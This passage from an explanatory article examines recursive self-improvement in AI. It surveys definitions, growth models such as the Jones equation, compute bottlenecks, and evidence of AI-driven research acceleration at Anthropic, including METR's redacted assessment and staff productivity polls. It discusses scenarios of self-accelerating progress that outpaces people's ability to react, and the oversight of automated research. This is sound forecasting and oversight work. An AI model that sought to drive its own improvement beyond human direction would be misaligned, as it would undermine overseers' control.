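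A system's level says little about how much it gains from the loop. Bai and colleagues had an AI model write code that tells a simulated two-armed robot how to perform a task. The model tested the code, read the results and revised it, while its own weights, prompts and tools stayed the same. They place this at the first three levels. It produced seven qualified skills across four tasks, but five of the seven came from a first draft that already met the targets. The revision loop had nothing to do in those cases, except confirm that the draft worked. (When they did compare the two approaches directly, revising an old version beat starting again in all eight trials.)

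*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of robotics research, separates a system's autonomy from the strength of the evidence for its improvement. Its strictest standard requires an improved improver to achieve larger gains on independent tests than the original does from the same starting point with the same resources. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar comparison between the revised method of improvement and the unchanged one. The ignition test in AIDE² made this kind of comparison, but the result was inconclusive. So even if a system rewrites its own method of improvement, as the fifth level requires, tests would still have to show that the new method is better.

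RAND, an American policy research organisation, published the other classification in October. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) classifies activities, whereas the five levels classify AI systems by what they can do. It sets a low threshold, using the term for systems "contributing to their own improvement", and finds that AI already automates significant parts of AI research. But no system that a company has disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

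An approach based on activities makes sense for a paper addressed to policymakers, who can more easily ask a company what its systems are doing than test what they could do. But companies don't yet report enough for this to work well. According to Sarma and colleagues, nobody systematically publishes the share of research that AI has automated, the compute used for experiments directed by AI, or how much of the improvement in models comes from ideas generated by AI. The last of these would be the most useful for determining whether AI is contributing its own research ideas or only carrying out people's ideas faster.

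AI companies have also needed thresholds for their safety frameworks, which describe how they assess the risks of new models. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes OpenAI's first such framework, from 2023, in which the company warned of an AI that "improves itself, which makes the system more capable of more improvements", and of a "concentrated burst of capability gains" too fast for people to anticipate or react to. This definition is based on feedback and speed. It doesn't mention whether people still take part, so a laboratory with many researchers still at work could meet it.

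More recently, companies have described their progress in terms of jobs. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated "researcher" by March 2028. According to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task when Claude can complete most of it from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. These descriptions are easier to picture than an elasticity, but they measure how much work AI does, and a company could meet them without improving its models any faster.

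### Four cases

The thresholds don't form a single order from least to most demanding. A laboratory can pass the test for acceleration without passing the one for automatability, or the other way round, as four cases show.

| Case | Does AI contribute? | Could AI do all the research? | Does progress speed up without more outside inputs? | Does capability become infinite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software helps to design better chips | Yes, if the software counts as AI | No | No | No |
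| AI writes most of a laboratory's code | Yes | The code alone can't show this | The code alone can't show this | The code alone can't show this |
| AI does everything, but progress slows | Yes | Yes, if its work is as good and as cheap as people's | No | No |
| People direct the work, and progress keeps accelerating | Yes | Possibly | Yes, if staff and compute stay fixed | No, while the human steps take a minimum time |

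The chip-design software is part of a feedback loop, because better chips can run better design software, but the loop is weak. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on industries from farming to semiconductors, which found that a 1 per cent advance in technology raises the rate of further discovery by well under 1 per cent. Companies have had to put in more and more research effort to keep semiconductors improving at a steady rate. Anyone who counts all feedback as recursive self-improvement has to include this case or explain why AI is different.

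The laboratory whose AI writes most of the code resembles Anthropic, and people usually have this case in mind when they argue about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. Musk would count it. Yang, quoted in Der Spiegel (2026), says it isn't yet genuine recursive self-improvement, because humans still choose which part of the code the AI should improve and have to check its work line by line. Yang thinks a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would work out the smaller tasks alone.

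Yang's second reason may not last. Favaro and Clark report that an automated reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code, and that staff have had to correct Claude less and less often over the past year. The first reason is harder to overcome, because they also found large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. Even if both reasons disappeared and AI could do the research, we still wouldn't know how quickly the research would advance.

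In the third case, the AI does all the work and progress still slows. The model of AI development in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this possibility as "frontier hardening", where each advance makes further improvement harder. Suppose each generation of AI does research twice as fast as the last, but the next improvement takes three times as much research to find. If the first generation took 12 months, the next would take 18 and the one after that 27. With no human involved, this would fully meet Favaro and Clark's definition of recursive self-improvement, but it would not count under Lambert's.

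The fourth case reverses those numbers. Research becomes three times as fast while the next improvement becomes only twice as hard to find, so the intervals are 12 months, then 8, then a little over 5. People could choose the direction of the research throughout, as long as they kept up. This is close to the future that Favaro and Clark think Anthropic is probably heading for, in which AI does most of the development, humans set directions and judge results, and efficiency gains compound. They argue that progress would accelerate like this even if Claude never developed good research taste.

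The work people still do limits recursive self-improvement. If they need at least two weeks to choose the direction of each new generation, no generation can take less time than that. Capability could still grow enormously, but it couldn't become infinite in a finite time. Ord's paper shows that this would require the time per generation to fall rapidly towards zero.

The time a hospital or a regulator has to prepare between new models would keep shrinking in the fourth case and keep growing in the third. Only the third case is certain to meet Favaro and Clark's definition.

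## When AI progress becomes self-accelerating

AI's help makes progress accelerate only if AI gets better at research faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. Economists had an equation for this relationship long before anyone applied it to AI.

### The Jones equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 to explain technological progress in whole economies. Several recent models of recursive self-improvement start from it, as Ord explains in the paper for Forethought. It is

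dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. In models of AI it usually means efficiency.
- dA/dt is how fast A is rising at a given moment.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda) allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. It is at most 1. At 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast.
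- β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. It is above 0, and the higher it is, the faster the easy ideas run out.

The growth rate, which is the rise in A as a proportion of A, shows whether progress is speeding up. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives a growth rate of δ L^λ A^(−β). With a fixed number of researchers, this rate can only fall as A rises. If β is 0.3, a tenfold rise in A halves it. With λ at 0.5, a company would then need four times as many researchers to restore the old rate. If β is 0.8, it would need about forty times as many.

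### When the researchers are software

Suppose that AI does all the research. Labour then depends on K, the compute available for running AI researchers, and on A, the amount of work they do with each unit of it. So L = K·A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ (K·A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ K^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If the company gets no new chips, K is fixed and δ K^λ is a constant. Whether growth speeds up then depends on the exponent, r = 1 + λ − β.

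A tenfold rise in A now gives the company ten times as much research labour on the same chips. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3, r is 1.2. The company needs only four times as much labour to keep growth steady, so the growth rate rises by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.7. The company then needs forty times as much labour to keep growth steady but has only ten times as much, so the growth rate halves.

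The difference soon becomes very large. The table shows how long each tenfold rise in efficiency would take if efficiency started out growing at a rate of 3x per year.

| r | First tenfold rise | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36 months | 72 months | 144 months |
| 1 | 25 months | 25 months | 25 months |
| 1.2 | 20 months | 13 months | 8 months |

When r is below 1, efficiency keeps rising, but each tenfold rise takes longer than the last. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, the times taken by successive tenfold rises shrink so fast that their sum is finite, so A reaches infinity on a particular date. In the bottom row, that date would be about four and a half years after the start.

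AI does all of the research in every row, so Good's argument needs the further condition that r is above 1.

Many papers instead use r for the ratio λ/β, which passes 1 at the same point. This ratio is easier to estimate from history because it is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists published estimates from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives a range of 1 to 4. Most central estimates are above 1, but the error bars are wide. One estimate for computer vision is 1.26, with error bars from 0.73 to 2.09.

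*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if the ratio is between 1.2 and 1.9, and stays there after AI has taken over all the research, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The calculation assumes that nothing else slows progress.

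It also assumes that research by AI will follow the same pattern as research by people, and that researchers are interchangeable, so that enough weak ones can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Ord adds that because A measures efficiency, the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour. Actual progress could be faster, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

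### Adding up the feedback loops

People and AI now do AI research together. Cunningham and colleagues' model allows for this by breaking the process into links and giving each link an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Progress in efficiency speeds up by itself if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1.

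Suppose that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and that a 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.8 per cent. The strength of this loop is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Past discoveries also affect how easy it is to make new ones, which creates a second loop that doesn't go through AI. In the Jones equation its strength is 1 − β, which is 0.7 if β is 0.3. The total is 1.1, which is above 1, so growth accelerates. If the same gain in capability sped up discovery by only half as much, the first loop would fall to 0.2 and the total to 0.9, and growth would slow down.

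The same rule applies when AI does everything. The two loops are then 1 − β and λ, and they add up to r.

Because the elasticities multiply, one low elasticity weakens the whole loop. An AI might become far better at writing code, but if the company was already waiting for experiments to finish, discovery would hardly speed up.

Elasticities can also change as AI improves. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the compute needed for that process, training would still take half as much compute as before, another example of Amdahl's law. Progress might accelerate for a while and then stall until AI or a person found a way to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" and expect AI progress to include some.

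*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* reaches a similar threshold using a different idea, the reproduction number from the study of epidemics and other chain reactions. If a small improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size, progress amplifies itself. This can be true of the whole industry without being true of any one company, because one company's better tools speed up research at another. According to the paper, speed alone is an unreliable test, because a loop that has only just passed the threshold may be too slow to notice.

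### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate for today's AI. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two successive Anthropic models, differ by one point.

On past trends, raising an AI's score by one point requires about 15 per cent more efficiency. Efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled every year, which suggests that 15 per cent more efficiency requires about 15 per cent more research effort. So for progress to keep up its pace without more people or chips, an AI that scores one point higher has to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

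The actual figure appears to be about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points comes to about 9 per cent a point. An average of 15 per cent a point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

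Both figures are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the benefit, and faster engineers don't speed up research by the same amount, because research also needs compute. But 9 per cent is an average, and the most recent points have probably helped more than the early ones.

The 15 per cent threshold could be wrong too. It relies on a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold yearly improvement. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, and the loop is already strong enough to meet it. But research inputs may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Chan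 and colleagues also conclude that AI's contribution hasn't reached the threshold but is probably getting closer.

Tadepalli's calculation, from October 2026, answers a different question. It asks whether progress would eventually keep accelerating if AI went on taking over research tasks as quickly as recent trends suggest, with no more people or chips. Two conditions have to hold:

- AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, or those tasks will hold up the rest.
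- AI must become more efficient quickly enough, or a company will be spreading a fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. Under these conditions, AI never has to take over every task, as long as the share left to people keeps shrinking fast enough.

To estimate how quickly AI takes over tasks, Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli then assumed a particular spread of short and long tasks in AI research, under which each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do.

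Each condition holds if a ratio is above 1. The ratio is 3.45 for taking over tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency, barely above the threshold. When Tadepalli ran simulations that varied all the uncertain numbers, both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges came from old and noisy data. The more reliable result is that efficiency was the weaker condition in 80 per cent of the simulations. Researchers also disagree about the efficiency number more than any other, with estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

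So today's loop may be too weak to sustain itself, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, but still be on course to become strong enough. However, Tadepalli's model includes only the compute used to run AI researchers, not the compute they would need for experiments and training.

### Can more thinking replace more chips?

If AI supplied a company with a million extra researchers, they would still have to share its chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how much this would limit research, using the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, perhaps by designing better experiments. If it is below 1, they are complements, and without more chips there is a limit to how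 fast research can go, however many researchers are added.

When the inputs to research are complements, the company could have an explosion only if each discovery made the next so much easier that even a fixed human staff would have caused one. Whitfill and Wu find that condition implausible.

One study used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Over that time compute became much cheaper relative to wages. For every 1 per cent fall in its relative price, the companies used about 2.6 per cent more compute per employee. That makes compute and labour strong substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58.

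A second version of the estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, rather than compute as such. Those models have grown so much that one such experiment now costs far more than it used to, even though each calculation costs less. On this assumption, the estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

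So the same 27 observations can support either conclusion, that chips are no obstacle or that they are close to an absolute one. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company and in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of large experiments a company could run is constant. They acknowledge that the second result in particular could be badly wrong.

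Tom Davidson had already replied to the general objection about limited computing power in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists have mostly estimated how well labour can replace equipment by studying other industries. If AI research were like American manufacturing, for example, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about six times faster. Davidson considers any limit below ten times implausible, based on discussions with AI researchers about what they could do with that much help. The researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and improve every part of the software. This is an informed judgement, as nobody has measured the limit.

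Davidson's stronger point is that better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips. When efficiency doubles, it can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Davidson also notes that over the previous ten years, the largest models grew faster than the supply of chips, so the world could run fewer experiments near their size, yet algorithms kept improving. This weighs against the objection that only experiments near that size count.

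That answer has a weakness, because training runs were getting bigger throughout those years. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. If so, a company with a fixed supply of chips might discover excellent algorithms but not benefit fully from them. But companies may have found that kind of algorithm because they knew they would soon have more chips and went looking for it. A company that expected no more chips would have reason to look for improvements that work at a smaller scale.

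Davidson put the chance of an explosion despite these bottlenecks at 10 to 40 per cent. By an explosion he meant at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) within a year, without more hardware. He expected any shortage of compute to matter mainly in the later stages, after AI had already greatly sped up research.

### Lambert's "lossy" self-improvement

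Nathan Lambert made a broader objection in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026. Lambert agrees that models now help to improve themselves, but thinks each round loses so much to friction that progress will look more linear than exponential.

One source of friction is that AI does best when it has a single number to improve, while a model's developers have to improve many things at once without making others worse. A model with a better test score also isn't always more useful. Lambert recalls that AutoML, a set of techniques for automating model design, caused excitement a few years ago but never changed his own job as a researcher.

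Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from having three or four agents, and some can use thirty or forty, but few people could think of three hundred useful tasks a day. Copies of one model tend to have similar ideas. Finally, people will continue to decide who gets the chips, because no company is likely to let an AI control billions of dollars' worth of compute unsupervised.

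Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment that gives some support to Lambert's second point. AI agents tried to make a small language model train faster, a task where each 1 per cent gain in speed costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars on a run. The experiment covered only one task, and the agents' results come from a single run.

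However, the Jones equation already includes much of this friction. In it, λ represents the diminishing returns to extra agents, and β represents the growing difficulty of research. In the example where r was 1.2, growth accelerated even though four times as many agents only doubled the speed of progress and ideas kept getting harder to find. To show that growth wouldn't accelerate, Lambert would need to show that these losses bring r below 1, and the essay doesn't estimate them.

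One reader of Interconnects asked whether the friction was permanent or "just today's bottleneck", which might shrink as models got better at dividing up research. Another suggested that researchers could turn much of their work into tasks that are easy to check, on which a company could use huge numbers of agents. This would help with the engineering, but it is less clear that it would help AI find the new approaches that progress needs once the current ones run out, which is Lambert's largest doubt.

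### How fast could it go?

If the loop is strong enough and no bottleneck stops it, A would reach infinity on a particular date, according to the Jones equation. Ord argues that this result depends on treating feedback as instantaneous, so that even the smallest gain in efficiency immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, a company has to find an improvement, build a system that uses it and put that system to work before the gain can feed back. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

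Suppose A starts at 2 and its rate of increase, per month, is its own square. If feedback were instantaneous, A would reach infinity in half a month. If each round of feedback took a month instead, A would go from 2 to 6, then to 42, then 1,806, and would pass 3.2 million after four months. A would still be finite on any date, because only a finite number of rounds could have happened by then.

Ord proves that A reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if infinitely many rounds take a finite total time and their gains add up to infinity. The first condition requires the generation time to approach zero fast enough, and it is by far the harder to meet. If the nth round takes 1/n months, A never reaches infinity, however large the gains are. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 months, which is only slightly shorter, A reaches infinity after about 100 months, even if that round adds just 1/n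 to A.

Accelerating growth therefore does not imply that a quantity will reach infinity. Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If this pattern continued, the measure would grow about 310-fold in the first year, but it would never become infinite, however long the pattern lasted.

Generation times probably can't get close to zero. An agent can rewrite its scaffold in seconds, but the gains are limited while the underlying model stays the same. Chan and colleagues note that a main training run can take three months or more. Companies could instead improve an existing model through post-training, or train more efficiently, but nobody knows how much that would help.

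Ord's best guess is that growth would speed up while AI shortened the generation time, then continue exponentially at a much faster rate, and finally level off as AI ran out of room to improve. This pattern would not make AI progress safe, because even if AI made research ten times faster and never accelerated it again, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

It would also be hard to know which path AI was on. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on every future round, so measurements over a few months or years can't prove that it will or won't. Close to the threshold, a small error could reverse the forecast. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning.

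## What has been measured inside AI companies

AI companies don't have to report their generation times, but some publish other figures about how much AI helps with their research. Anthropic has published the most, so much of the evidence comes from one company that chose what to count and what to release.

### Code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic counted only lines that reached production and that it could trace to Claude. The figure is probably a little low, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other programs, not from people. The company's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental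 code.

This is enough to pass the lowest threshold, feedback, but it can't show whether AI has reached any of the others.

The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The rate had been flat for four years before it began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it. It rose faster in 2026, when models started working alone for longer. The timing is fairly good evidence that AI caused the increase.

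But the company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but it isn't obvious that they sped up the development of the next model.

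Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much an eightfold increase in code raises research productivity. The gain must be smaller than eightfold, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, then applied several standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. The assumption about conciseness is the most doubtful, because an agent that takes 200 lines to do what a person did in 100 doubles the count without doing any more work. Kwa calls the conclusion a personal opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

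### Experiments with a fixed goal

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

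The size of the 52-fold speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Engineers have already worked for years on the code for Anthropic's main training runs, so the result doesn't mean that the company can now train Claude 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all started from the same code. It shows a very large improvement at one kind of research task, in which somebody else has set the goal and a program can measure success.

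A second experiment gave the AI more freedom. Anthropic asked agents running on Claude to investigate whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is an open problem in AI safety. The experiment measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak model's own score and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 80, for example, a method that scored 70 would have closed half the gap.

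Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, while the agents recovered 97 per cent. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

This is the best evidence in Anthropic's June essay that research can be automated. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, far more than two people can work in a week, and the computing cost about $18,000, which may well be comparable to the cost of two researchers at a leading AI company for the same week. However, this was one project, and the agents didn't do everything a research team often has to do. People chose the problem and decided how to score it, and the method the agents found didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

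### Choosing what to do next

Anthropic also tried to measure research judgement, in which its people still have the advantage. It searched records of real sessions in which a researcher and Claude investigated a problem together, and found 129 moments when the researcher was about to take an unhelpful detour. It showed various models the work up to that moment and asked each what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's.

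Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice in 51 per cent of 129 cases, and Mythos Preview beat it in 64 per cent. Chance alone could move either figure by about 8 points.

The person had chosen badly in all of these moments, so their choices were easier to beat. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time, which also shows that the judge wasn't just favouring the AI's suggestions. If the rates of 64 and 20 per cent held for all of a researcher's decisions, the model would win more than half the time only if the researcher chose badly at more than two thirds of the steps. A good researcher doesn't do that, so the test doesn't show that Claude could take over these decisions.

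Asking the model could still be useful, even if its judgement is worse than the researcher's overall. A researcher who is about to waste an afternoon has a fair chance of getting a better idea from the model, as long as they can recognise it as better. That would strengthen the feedback loop.

### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude was leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company arrived at this number by going through internal records, including Slack messages, and grading the work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI does everything from identifying the problem to deploying the solution.

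At AL3, Claude "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", doing most of a task under supervision. In August, more than 90 per cent of the work was at one of these two levels, and none was at AL5.

The word "leads" is stronger than the definition supports, because a person still gives the prompt and supervises the result. Leading 26 per cent of the work also doesn't mean producing 26 per cent of the progress. By Amdahl's law, if those tasks had taken 26 per cent of the total time and Claude now did them instantly, research would be only about 1.35 times faster. Most of any larger speed-up would have to come from the tasks on which people and Claude work together.

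The rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months is more striking than the level, although Anthropic calls the index a prototype and graded its own records. The index measures how far Anthropic has automated its research, which may be less than it could automate, and doesn't show whether the models are improving any faster. Anthropic plans to publish it regularly. The company also said that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform.

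### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure this. Its staff had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and on 5 November it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, but did not try the unreleased models themselves.

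The main measurement, the 1.9-fold speed-up in benchmark scores since October 2025, comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and not the choices METR had to make about how to analyse the scores, which matter a great deal.

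| Estimate | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| The same data with other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from other developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's own earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement, which also draws on other evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

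The assumptions about difficulty matter because a benchmark index has no natural unit. A rise from 150 to 160 is as large an advance as a rise from 140 to 150 only if the index correctly reflects how much harder the harder tasks are. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean there was hardly any acceleration.

Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR also warns that the company's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later progress look faster. But some growth rates had risen again recently, so an average over the whole year could be too low.

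METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It judges, without a formal calculation, that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagree among themselves about the share. If the company's pace of progress has doubled, METR's estimate implies that without AI it would be about 1.2 times what it was before. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

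AI mostly assists people. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more of them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although staff described "signs of life". METR's assessment is therefore strong evidence of feedback, and evidence against automatability as of October.

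METR also found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team hadn't expected a large acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz takes the report as a sign that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. His reading extrapolates a trend whose starting speed could be anywhere in the table's range.

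### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. Readers can't check the central conclusion, and METR acknowledges that they have to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

There are some reasons to trust that judgement. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. But METR needs companies to give it access again, and it admits that criticising redactions could make them less willing. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides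 its compute between capabilities and safety.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, because a method that sped up one company's research would probably speed up another's.

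Anthropic's public account had already differed from its private one. Brinsa recounts that the company's public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

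That small difference matters because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for risks from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands relative to its safety policy. A month later, the company did not appear to have done so.

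### Twelve times as productive

People who work at Anthropic report much larger gains than METR found. In March 2026, the company polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent thought they got about four times as much done with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. By October, the average answer for the most capable internal model was about twelve times. The Indian Express reports that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

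The October number comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. METR considered it very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The March poll was more careful, but Anthropic still expected the true gain to be somewhat lower than fourfold. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

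One outside estimate was much lower. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated a speed-up of about 1.6 times in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. It came out before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it may not account for that model.

A twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. Suppose that 55 per cent of the time it takes to improve a model is spent on work that is now twelve times faster, and the other 45 per cent is spent on training runs, meetings and waiting for results, which take as long as before. By Amdahl's law, the whole process would go about twice as fast.

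Programmers can also misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced programmers listed tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the programmers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster. Afterwards they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer with AI than without it.

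Most of the programmers in this trial used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than today's models, and they knew their own code so well that an assistant had little to add. The trial therefore shouldn't be cited as evidence that AI slows programmers down in late 2026. It does show that skilled people can be wrong about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down. Anthropic's staff use much better tools, but they judge their own speed in the same way.

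METR started a larger version of the trial in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe its problems in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. More and more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who gain the most from AI have the strongest reason to refuse, so the results probably understated how much the tools help. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably measure the time of people who ran several agents at once. The researchers thought AI was probably helping programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but they had only very weak evidence of how much.

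So as the tools improve, it gets harder to measure how much they help. Cunningham and colleagues reached their figure of 9 per cent a point using a fourfold figure that rests on the same sort of self-report.

### Other companies

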